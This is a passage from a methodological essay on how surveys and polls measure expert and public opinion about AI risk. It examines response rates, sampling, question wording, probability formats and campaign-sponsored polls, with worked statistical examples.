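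The response rate depends on which responses and invitations are counted. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6% for the UCL survey, which is the 7,595 people who started it divided by all those invited. The 5,318 who finished are 5.3%, and the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed are 4.3%, the basis for Grace's statement that the response was 4%. Her 15% for the ESPAI excludes addresses that bounced and includes people who did not finish. Finished questionnaires as a share of all addresses contacted were 13% for the ESPAI and 5% for the UCL survey.

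Grace is right that the UCL team did less about nonresponse. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly, but they report no comparison with nonrespondents like the one in the ESPAI. However, both surveys have low response rates, and the one with the lower rate is not necessarily more biased.

The two surveys also conflict much less than their publicity suggests. The UCL figure is the share of people whose greatest worry was existential risk. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* presents it as a corrective to headlines about extinction. But a researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The ESPAI's respondents seem to have had similar priorities, since 86% of those asked thought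 AI-driven false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario.

The 3% is also a narrow count. Another 4% named alignment and control, meaning keeping AI in line with human values or under human control, and 1% named disempowerment. Some answers may fall under more than one heading, so the three together come to at most 8.4%. Karanam herself writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". The UCL survey is probably the one to use for finding out what AI researchers would like governments to deal with first, but it doesn't measure how many think extinction is a serious possibility.

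In the UCL survey, about half of the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5% of those who thought it inevitable and 1% of those who disagreed. A sampling frame with a larger share of people who thought it inevitable would have made the profession look more worried about these risks.

### Experts chosen for their concern

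The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and the wider field of existential risk, surveyed attendees in February 2026. Respondents' median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

The attendees have thought about the question far more than most of the ESPAI's respondents, which is a reason to take their arguments seriously. But the figure can't be used to estimate what AI experts think, because hardly anyone becomes a leader in this field without first deciding that the danger is large. The organisers chose whom to invite, and the published results cover only the 59 people who agreed to share their answers. Some attendees also said they were counting different outcomes. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant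 chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

Adding such people to a sample of researchers changes the result substantially. Three-quarters of the 59 gave a probability of at least 14%. If half of a group were like them and half were like the ESPAI's respondents, at least 56% would give a probability of 10% or more, compared with 38% in the ESPAI alone. An organiser could turn a minority into a majority this way while inviting only people with a good claim to be experts.

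The definition of an AI expert can be much looser than this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* counts 111 people as AI experts because they had taken graduate courses in machine learning or had worked with it professionally for at least a year. Most of the ESPAI's respondents would qualify, but so would a student who had taken graduate courses but never published anything, and who therefore could not have been in the ESPAI.

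### The age of the answers

The ESPAI paper came out in a journal in October 2025, but respondents answered the survey in October 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and Grace wrote in an October 2025 post that the results were "coming soon". Early in 2026 that post was still the latest on the AI Impacts blog, with no 2024 results listed. The UCL survey and the summit survey are more recent, but neither asked a broad sample of researchers for a probability. Anyone quoting the 5% should therefore give the year and use the past tense.

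## Checking what the wording did to the answers

The 2023 ESPAI produced several different figures for what looks like the same belief because its organisers asked about it in several ways. Replies from all 18,459 researchers with working addresses would have removed any bias from who responded, but the figures would still have differed.

Organisers can detect such a framing effect by randomly splitting the sample between wordings. If a share p₁ of the n₁ people in one group gives a certain answer, and a share p₂ of the n₂ people in the other, the standard error of the difference is:

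√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Chance alone rarely produces a gap of more than two standard errors. With 1,000 people in each group and shares near 50%, the standard error of the gap is 2.2 points, so a gap of five points or more is probably due to the wording.

This comparison works even if the sample is biased, because any excess of worried researchers will be in both groups. A survey with a 15% response rate can give good evidence of how much the wording affected respondents' answers, even if its estimates of overall opinion are doubtful.

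### Asking for a year or for a probability

In the ESPAI, Grace and colleagues used two formats to ask when AI would reach various milestones. Half of the respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within certain numbers of years. The other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Each person kept the same format throughout the survey.

One milestone was high-level machine intelligence (machines that beat human workers at every task). The organisers fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found when the average reached 50%. The average reached 50% at 17 years for the 875 people who gave years and at 34 years for the 837 who gave probabilities. People who gave probabilities also predicted later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The published forecast of 2047, 24 years after the 2023 survey, combines the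 two groups.

The dates on the form may explain part of the gap. For this milestone they were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and a respondent with no firm view might put 50% on the last date because it seems a natural end point. Some respondents also misunderstood the task. Across all the milestones, about 200 of 2,752 respondents gave probabilities that fell for later dates, which cannot be right because the question was whether AI would have reached the milestone by each date. Some sets of three probabilities added up to 100%, as if the respondent had been dividing a total among the dates. The organisers removed clearly mistaken answers but could not have detected milder misunderstandings.

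Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, tested both formats on the same people, who completed some of the same forms in the first and last of five surveys with the formats swapped. Answers were more reliable when people gave a value for a fixed probability. This is a reason to prefer that format, but it doesn't make 17 years the better forecast, since people can be consistently wrong.

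Other researchers have copied the split. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey that asked AI researchers and the public whether AI could have experiences of its own, and gave each person either fixed dates or fixed probabilities. The form first explained the scale, for example that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not. This explanation takes each respondent a few seconds and should prevent some of the errors that Grace and colleagues had to delete.

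### All tasks or all occupations

The ESPAI organisers also asked when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every task. In 2022 the gap was 104 years, with forecasts of 2060 for every task and 2164 for every occupation.

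These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. If anything, the milestone for occupations should come first, because some human tasks are not part of any job. A respondent could still think the two milestones differ, perhaps because doing a job well also involves choosing and combining tasks.

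The questions about tasks and about all occupations differed in several ways, although people often attribute the 69-year gap between the answers to a change of one word. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs.

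To find out which difference matters, the organisers could vary all three independently:

- "tasks" or "occupations"
- with or without the instruction about scientific activity
- with or without the earlier questions about particular jobs

That makes eight versions, with about 350 of the 2,778 respondents answering each. Every comparison would still use the whole sample. For example, half of the respondents would see "tasks" and half "occupations", whatever else was on their form.

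The wording affects some parts of the forecast much more than others. The dates for a 10% chance were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, a gap of only ten years. Both versions therefore give a similar answer to whether researchers thought full automation could come soon, but a single "expected date" taken from one of them could be off by several decades.

Some changes in wording have no visible effect. Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and showed half of them an extra example of such research, about reducing bias in AI systems. The two groups gave almost identical answers, so the researchers combined them. A difference was plausible, because bias is a more familiar concern than human extinction.

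### Four ways of asking about extinction

Nearly all respondents answered two questions about the worst outcomes. One, the source of the headline 5%, covered five long-run outcomes. For the other, the organisers randomly assigned one of three wordings, all asking for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
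|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome (e.g. human extinction), as one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |

Adding a 100-year deadline to the question reduced the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance from 47% to 41%. The standard error of that difference is 2.4 points, so it is probably real. The drop is logically correct rather than a framing effect, because an event is less likely to happen within 100 years than to ever happen.

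The question about losing control went the other way. Losing control of AI is one way that AI advances could cause human extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. But 51% of respondents gave the narrower event at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the broader one. Mentioning a specific cause may make a disaster easier to imagine. The difference could also be luck, because chance alone would produce a gap of four points or more about one time in ten.

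A four-point gap in the share of people answering at least 10% was enough to double the median from 5% to 10%, because many people give one of those two round numbers and the share crossed one half. Readers who saw only the medians would think the wording mattered more than it did. Publishing the share above a threshold as well as the median avoids this.

The same people gave lower answers when the worst outcome was one of five. With the three extinction wordings pooled, 47% of respondents put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, but 38% gave the worst outcome that much when they divided 100% among the five. The five-outcome question should have drawn higher answers, since it assumed that the machines would exist and counted any extremely bad result. Respondents may have given the worst outcome less because they had to leave room for the good ones. The extinction questions also came at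 the end of the survey, so the order could explain the difference.

Answers to the question variants agree well enough to support a cautious conclusion. Grace argues that if a randomly chosen group gives a median of 5% for the next 100 years, the median researcher must put the risk over all time at 5% or more. This works because random assignment makes the groups alike, so the answer to a narrow question sets a minimum for the answer to a broader one. The 38% and the 51% are equally valid results, and an honest summary gives both.

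### What "extinction or disempowerment" hides

The wording in the last three rows of the table combines two outcomes: AI kills everyone, or people survive but permanently lose control of their future. A respondent who gives these outcomes probabilities of 9% and 1% would answer 10%. So would a respondent who gives them 0.5% and 9.5%, even though the first respondent thinks extinction is 18 times as likely as the second does.

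Grace says the organisers chose the broader wording to include scenarios that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. She accepts that this leaves unknown how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, but says there is some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and the AI researchers she talks to seem to worry more about other things. If only a tenth of the median 5% refers to extinction, a headline about a 5% chance of human extinction, such as Gizmodo's, overstates the respondents' view tenfold.

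The distinction between extinction and disempowerment also matters for policy. A remote refuge with food and seeds might protect humanity against extinction, but it would do little for people who had permanently lost control to machines. Some people, like one attendee at the 2026 summit on existential security, don't think disempowerment would necessarily be bad.

The word "similarly" leaves more to the respondent's interpretation. One person might include a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI, because most people would have lost their power, while another might count only cases where machines are in charge. The loss-of-control wording is narrower, since a dictator who controls his AI systems has not lost control of them, but it also brings a particular story to mind.

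Splitting the question may also distort the answers, because people may give two specific outcomes probabilities that add up to more than they would give the combination. An organiser could test for this by asking half the sample about the combined outcome and the other half about each part, then comparing the first half's answers with the sum of the second half's. A simpler option is to keep the existing question and add a follow-up asking how much of the percentage is for literal extinction, which would leave the series that began in 2022 intact.

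### 5% or 1 in 15 million

The largest wording effect comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risks of various global disasters. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduces the tournament's results.

The institute also asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, as a percentage. Their median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute first showed people ten example probabilities, including those of a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to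 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 400 million lives, and a 1-in-15-million chance means about 530. A government could reasonably make preventing extinction a priority given the first estimate and ignore the risk given the second.

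The design doesn't show what caused the fall. The institute changed the response format and added the examples at the same time, and it surveyed the same people again instead of randomly assigning them to different versions. Those who answered the follow-up had also already thought about the question.

The format may affect the answers by itself. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a risk as larger when they read it as "1 in 20" than as "5%". Somebody who wants to express "possible but very unlikely" might therefore give a much lower probability when filling in a 1-in-X blank. A commenter on the institute's announcement argued similarly that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low and a 1-in-1,000 chance sounds high. Another commenter suspected that the examples mattered more, because a list of rare events suggests that the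 answer should also be a low probability. The median answer, 1 in 15 million, was indeed close to the 1 in 10 million listed for a newborn becoming president.

### Does this undermine the surveys of researchers?

If AI researchers are as easily swayed as college graduates, the ESPAI's 5% means very little. Grace doubts they are, for several reasons.

Simple rounding doesn't easily explain why the graduates' median was 5% in one survey and far below 0.0001% in the other. A person who believes the chance is 0.0001%, and feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. Some graduates may instead have had no number in mind and chosen one that looked small on a scale from 0 to 100.

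She also points out that many ESPAI respondents gave 10%, 50% or other large numbers, and that these people are unlikely to have meant tiny ones. It would be odd if many people in a group really meant 10% or more and hardly any meant 5%. This is a stronger argument, and it supports the median less well than it supports the finding that 38% of respondents gave at least 10%.

She also argues that if people eventually settle on the lower estimates, those who have thought more about AI risk should already have compared it with rare events and lowered their estimates. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject instead gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. This is weak evidence because, as Grace and colleagues note, worried people are more likely to think about AI risk in the first place.

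Finally, she says that researchers have seen the effect only once, and that even if it is real, the lower answers are not necessarily the more accurate ones. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *#200*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the tournament's estimates could be too high or too low.

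An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that even if the change of format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 rather than 750,000, it would still transform their conclusions.

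### What a replication should test

A replication needs to separate the response format from the examples, which means filling in the rest of this table:

| | No examples | Rare events as examples | Everyday events as examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | First survey: median 5% | Not in either survey | Not in either survey |
| Answer as 1 in X | Not in either survey | Follow-up survey: median 1 in 15 million | Not in either survey |

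Commenters on the announcement suggested some of the missing versions. People answering in percentages could see the lightning example as 0.0003%, and people answering in odds could see a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). Comparing answers across all the versions would show whether the format or the examples made the difference.

The respondents should include AI researchers, since the dispute is about their answers. An organiser needs about 400 people in each group, or 2,400 for all six, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the share giving at least 10%. The ESPAI had 2,637 answers to its extinction questions in 2023, so a survey of that size could be large enough. Detecting a difference close to the graduates' would take far fewer people.

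The organisers should also ask about some rare events that have a known frequency and are not among the examples. If people who fill in 1-in-X blanks consistently give figures that are far too low for those events, there is less reason to trust their figure for extinction. In the discussion of *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, which covers the institute's plans for such research, a commenter suggests prioritising finding out whether errors are likely to be too high or too low. The commenter also notes that a few people who write 0.00001% when they mean 0.001% will hardly affect a median. But the graduates' median moved, so many of them must have changed their answers.

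Finally, the organisers could restate each answer in another format and let the respondent revise it. Someone who typed 5% would see it restated as 1 in 20, and someone who wrote 1 in 15 million would see it restated as about 0.000007%, or a fiftieth of the chance of dying from lightning. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving readers the same figure in more than one format, and this should work equally well for respondents. If the two groups' answers converged after revision, the revised answers would be a better guide to what they believe than the original ones.

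### A share of votes reported as a probability

Organisers can also make a mistake after collecting the answers, by describing them as answers to a different question, as happened in the first wave of LEAP. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) describes the question and the correction that followed.

The institute gave panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow". The institute first reported these averages as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

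Three invented panellists could all answer 30% for "rapid" and disagree about how likely it is to win the vote:

| Panellist | What they expect in 2030 | Expected share choosing "rapid" | Chance that most choose "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% of the panel will certainly choose it | 30% | 0% |
| Ben | 30% chance that everybody chooses it, otherwise nobody does | 30% | 30% |
| Carla | 50% chance that 60% of the panel choose it, otherwise nobody does | 0.5 × 60% = 30% | 50% |

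The expected share equals the probability of the scenario only in a case like Ben's, where the facts in 2030 will be so clear that everybody votes the same way. Even Ben could reasonably answer 0% instead of 30%, because he thinks the most likely outcome is that nobody chooses "rapid". Bouchard makes this point with a survey that asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. The sensible answers are close to 0% or 100%, and neither is the probability of an eruption.

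The institute asked the question this way because no official body will announce in 2030 whether progress was rapid. The panel's own vote will serve as the result, and the institute can reward people who predict it well. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, initially defended presenting the answers as probabilities, with the qualification that they referred to which scenario would best match reality. But Murphy also said that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, while Bouchard considered that scenario close to human-level general intelligence. If people disagree this much about what a scenario means, they will probably not vote unanimously in 2030.

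By early December 2025, after criticism from Bouchard and a blogger who writes as titotal, the institute had corrected the report and its announcement. It now describes the 23% figure as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. It had previously presented the figure as a probability, which the panel had not been asked to give.

Bouchard's original complaint was about the scenarios. Panellists had to choose among three, and even in the slow one, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A panellist who expected little progress had no matching option, and the description might have led others to treat large advances as the minimum. Murphy replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too, and that a longer list of scenarios would have made the survey more tiring. AI has improved a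 lot at such jobs since then, so the slow scenario now looks less ambitious. To measure how much the scenarios influenced the answers, the institute would have to show a random half of the panel a version that includes a scenario of almost no progress. Murphy said that LEAP was including tests of framing and would publish more about them.

### Rules for asking and for quoting

Anyone commissioning a survey on AI risk should split the sample across at least two wordings of the most important question. The wordings should differ in only one respect, or the result will be as hard to interpret as the gap between the answers about tasks and occupations. Testing the questions on a few people first also helps. AI Impacts had test respondents think aloud as they completed the survey, which can reveal misunderstandings that would not show up in the final data.

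The organisers should publish the exact text, the number of answers and the result for every variant, including those that made no difference. Otherwise they, or a journalist, can quote only the variant that suits them. Anyone quoting the results should give either the range across variants or one figure with its wording. They must also say if respondents were predicting other people's answers.

Comparisons over time should stay within one wording, because pooling several can create a trend even if nobody changes their mind. In 2022, 149 people answered the ESPAI's general extinction question and 162 answered the one about losing control. In 2023, the numbers were 1,321 and 661, and another 655 answered a version with a 100-year deadline. If the share giving a probability of at least 10% had been the same for each wording in both years, at its 2023 level, the pooled share would still have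 fallen from 49% in 2022 to 47% in 2023, because the mix of wordings changed.

Mixing formats can also exaggerate a real trend. The combined 2022 forecast put high-level machine intelligence 37 years away, while the 2023 respondents who gave years put it 17 years away. Comparing those two figures would suggest that the date had moved 20 years closer. Grace and colleagues compared only the people who gave years in each round and found a shift of about 12 years (95% interval roughly 8 to 17). They also kept a mistake from an earlier survey, in which the question about high-level machine intelligence offers 40 years as its last date where the others offer 50. Correcting it would have made it harder to tell a change of opinion from the effect of changing the question.

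## Judging polls of the general public

Nobody has a list of email addresses for all US adults, so pollsters can't email their whole target population as AI Impacts did with authors at AI venues. They either pick people at random from another list, such as postal addresses, or use volunteers. Question wording also varies a great deal, especially when a campaign group pays for the poll.

### Random recruitment and opt-in panels

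The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* describes a careful version of random recruitment. About once a year Pew, a non-partisan research organisation, posts letters with a small advance payment to a random sample of US households, drawn from a postal file that covers 90–98% of the population. Pew invites the adult in each household whose birthday comes next, so that the person keenest on surveys can't simply volunteer. People who accept join a panel and answer surveys for years, with a few taking part by telephone.

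Other pollsters draw their samples from lists of registered voters. Fox News used a national voter file for one poll on AI. Interviewers spoke to 116 people on landlines and 635 on mobile phones, and another 250 answered online after receiving a text message.

An opt-in web panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for money or gift cards. The company that runs it typically fills quotas, which are target numbers for each group. If it needs 1,000 adults, it may stop admitting men once 480 have answered. It then weights the answers to correct for remaining differences between the sample and the population. Neither quotas nor weights can ensure that the sample's opinions match the public's, because the women who joined the panel, for example, may not think like the women who didn't.

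Pew also weights its responses, but unlike an opt-in company, it knows each panel member's chance of being invited. For its August 2024 survey on AI, it invited every Hispanic man on the panel and only some of the other members. If it had invited half of the others, each of them would have started with twice the weight of each Hispanic man. Pew then adjusts the weights to match population figures and trims the most extreme ones.

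Of the 5,961 members Pew invited, 5,410 answered, or 91%. But most people ignore the original letter inviting them to join the panel, and some members later leave. Counting them too, Pew puts the response rate at 3%. That is far below the 15% for the 2023 ESPAI, so random recruitment does not rule out nonresponse bias. The advantage of random recruitment is that nearly everyone had a chance to be asked, whereas an opt-in panel also leaves out people who never came across it or had no interest in joining. In the vaccine surveys, the panel that Ipsos recruited by post came closest to the official count.

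Polls about AI can easily miss people who rarely go online. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel in June and July 2026. Of those who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. Non-users made up 21% of the public and heavy users 34%. In a panel with 10% non-users and 50% heavy users, the overall figure would be 36% instead of 39%. Weighting by age and education would only partly remove this small error.

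The published margin of error shows how much precision the weighting cost. For a share near 50%, the effective sample size after weighting is:

(0.98 / margin)²

Pew's margin of 1.6 points corresponds to a random sample of about 3,750. A poll of 1,004 likely voters that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2026 has a margin of 4.7 points, which corresponds to a random sample of about 435, so its responses must have been weighted heavily. Neither margin includes the selection error that Meng's formula describes.

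### Comparing the public with AI experts

Pew wanted to compare the public with AI experts but found no list of them, so it made one. It collected the names of authors and speakers at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024 and removed people who lived outside the United States, which left 8,377 names. It found email addresses for 7,933 of them, and 1,013 of those people (13%) took part.

Pew drew its experts from a wider range of conferences than the ESPAI did. They included FAccT and AIES, the ethics conferences that the ESPAI left out, and trade events such as the AI Summit New York, so a speaker who had never published research could count as an expert. Few people answered the first invitations, so Pew waited for the autumn term, tested a $25 gift card on 400 people before offering it to everyone, and rewrote the invitation to emphasise the topic. AI Impacts had deliberately kept the topic vague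 in its invitations. Pew could not weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows the true mix of AI experts.

According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years. 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public.

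The odds of optimism were 56/44 among the experts and 17/83 among the public. For selection alone to have produced this gap, optimistic experts would have to have been about six times as likely to answer as other experts, which isn't plausible. A response ratio of 1.5 is plausible and would lower the experts' 56% to 46%, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain. This gap concerns general optimism, though, and as the ESPAI showed, optimists can still take the risk of extinction seriously.

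### Polls that campaigners publish

The Future of Life Institute released a poll alongside its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, covers 2,000 adults who answered online, either after a text message or through a panel. Its margin of error of 2.2 points is calculated for a simple random sample of 2,000 and isn't increased to account for the weighting.

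Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" before answering questions about it. The description fairly presented both proponents' expectations of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks. It also included the claim that many AI researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI "within months or even weeks", but left out researchers who disagree. Few respondents expected the transition to be quick, so this claim can't have persuaded many of them.

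The main result was that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until its developers had shown it to be safe and controllable. Another 16% were ambivalent, and 16% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible or through normal business processes. Hardin quotes the institute's Max Tegmark as saying in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Tegmark got 95% by subtracting the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible" from the total. His figure includes people who were ambivalent or unsure and the roughly 11% who chose normal business processes, so 64% is the better figure to quote.

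In the same poll, 66% of respondents rated "potential extinction of humanity" a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could honestly give that rating, so it does not measure how likely respondents think extinction is. All six risks on the list scored between 61% and 66%, so respondents hardly distinguished extinction from a "transformation of human society and values".

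Bryson Gillette also reports that people who know more about AI worry more. Of those with a high knowledge score, 79% gave extinction as a good reason, against 48% of those with a low score. But the score includes whether people believe that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believe this will naturally find AI more dangerous, so the link is partly circular.

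The institute's next poll supported the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles that it launched with other groups in March 2026. The poll surveyed 1,004 likely voters from web panels over two days in February, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the full wording and results. The AI questions began with six pairs of opposing statements, and in the published text the declaration's side is always Statement A. The last pair set "AI should serve people, not replace them" against "AI progress should move fast", with a paragraph of further claims attached to each. Respondents chose Statement A by 80% to 10%, with 10% unsure.

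Each statement was a bundle. A voter who wanted strict protection for children and light rules for everyone else had to accept the whole of one bundle or choose "Not sure". Respondents then rated 34 principles, all worded so that agreement meant support for the declaration. Several are hard to reject:

| Phrase | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Keeping Humans in Charge" | This heading was part of the question and praises the position before the respondent has read it |
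| AI monopolies that "stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship" must be avoided | The question assumes that the monopolies do harm |
| Companies must not be allowed to "exploit children" | Nobody defends exploitation, so agreement doesn't show which rules people want |
| No superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, "with strong public support" | It sets two conditions, and a respondent may want only one |

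Both polls let people give no opinion. On the February poll's question about superintelligence, 69% agreed with a ban, 9% disagreed and 24% chose "Not Sure". The highlights in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a summary for the public, include the first two figures but leave out the 24%.

Loaded questions don't always produce a wrong answer. The summary calls the 80–10 result an 8-to-1 margin and a "clear public mandate" for guardrails. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked neutrally how much the government had done to regulate AI, 68% said too little, 8% said too much and 22% said about the right amount. The public does want more regulation, by a wide margin, and a campaigner could have shown this without the bundles. The evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence is weaker, because the 64% and the 69% both come from polls by the same sponsor.

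### Neutral polls on human extinction

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race. In late 2024, 36% were very or somewhat concerned, according to MarketingProfs. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites 37% for March 2025. YouGov (2025) reports a further rise in a later poll that year.

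In a more recent YouGov survey, 41% of respondents were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. This result does not continue the earlier series, because respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

A poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, used a different question. In it, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

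| Poll | What people were asked about extinction | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Is it a good reason not to develop superhuman AI? | 66% |
| YouGov | Are you concerned that a technology will cause it? | 41% |
| YouGov, March 2025, in the Future of Life Institute's summary | Are you concerned that AI will cause it? | 37% |
| Jain, mid-2026 | Is it likely that AI will cause it? | 27% |

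The shares fall as the question gets closer to asking for a prediction. People can be concerned about an event they think is unlikely, so the 37% and the 27% don't conflict. None of these questions asked for a probability, and "likely" may mean 20% to one voter and 80% to another. The questions also don't count people who expect humans to survive but permanently lose control to machines.

### Opinions that people form on the spot

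Many people have not thought about superintelligence until a pollster asks. They answer based on whatever comes to mind and the wording of the question, and might answer differently next month.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center put the same questions to 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64 for AI's impact on the country and 0.55 for new data centres in their area, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. Some people had good reason to change their minds, since opposition to data centres rose from 49% to 61%. But the correlation was only 0.66 for how often people used AI, a question about behaviour, so some of the instability must come from real changes in people's lives or from the answer scales.

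The overall share who rated AI's impact negative hardly moved, from 42% to 39%. Random changes in people's answers mostly cancel out in a large sample, but a loaded question can skew the result by pushing all the undecided in the same direction. Wording therefore matters most on subjects that people have not considered.

A "not sure" option shows how many people are undecided. In the Annenberg survey, 8% were unsure about AI's impact on the country as a whole, but 30% were unsure about its effect on competition with China. Without that option, those 30% would have had to invent an opinion or skip the question.

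### The tendency to agree

Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, lists an Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it, so at least 42% agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but a campaigner for a slowdown could quote only the first result, and a software company could quote only the second.

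The problem is clearer in a March 2026 poll of 2,200 adults for Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group. Only 11% disagreed that decisions about lethal force should involve human judgement, yet 29% agreed when asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to take a life on their own (ARI, *National Tracking Poll*, 2026). The second question called for a yes or no but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which probably made the responses less reliable.

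One remedy is to ask about both directions in the same sentence. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether AI would bring a decrease in the number of job opportunities, an increase, or not much of a difference, so people inclined to agree had no single statement to agree with. Even so, 70% expected a decrease and 7% an increase, so a large majority is not in itself a sign of a loaded question.

Another remedy is to put opposite statements to the same people. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5% of respondents agreed that using AI in science and technology would have unintended harmful outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have unintended valuable ones. Both statements can be true, but the gap of about 18 points is more informative than either majority alone.

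### Careless answers

Some respondents click through a survey without reading it. Their effect on a result depends on how common the answer is:

published share = (1 − c) × true share + c × g

Here c is the share of careless respondents and g is the chance that a careless respondent picks the answer. Suppose 10% are careless and half of them tick "likely" for extinction. If 1% of attentive people think extinction likely, the poll will show 5.9%, nearly six times as many. If 24% do, the poll will show about 27%. Carelessness therefore can't explain much of Jain's figure, but it could explain most of a result of 5% or less.

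The February 2026 poll asked respondents twice, in identical words, whether AI companies must represent their systems' capabilities honestly. At question 27, 83% agreed and 1% strongly disagreed. At question 53, 76% agreed and 8% strongly disagreed. Strong disagreement rose from 1–4% in the first section of the principles to mostly 7–10% in the last three sections, probably because people grew tired and some began clicking the last option. On one of the later questions, 10% of respondents disagreed that companies must not be allowed to exploit children, which few of them can have meant. The institute's summary reports the 83% but not the 76%.

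The pollsters tried to deal with inattention by asking about fictional politicians and policies and giving less weight to people who failed the test. Such checks catch people who never pay attention more easily than people who stop paying attention halfway through 55 questions. Pew looks for respondents who leave many questions blank or always choose the first or last answer, and it removed five of them from its August 2024 survey.

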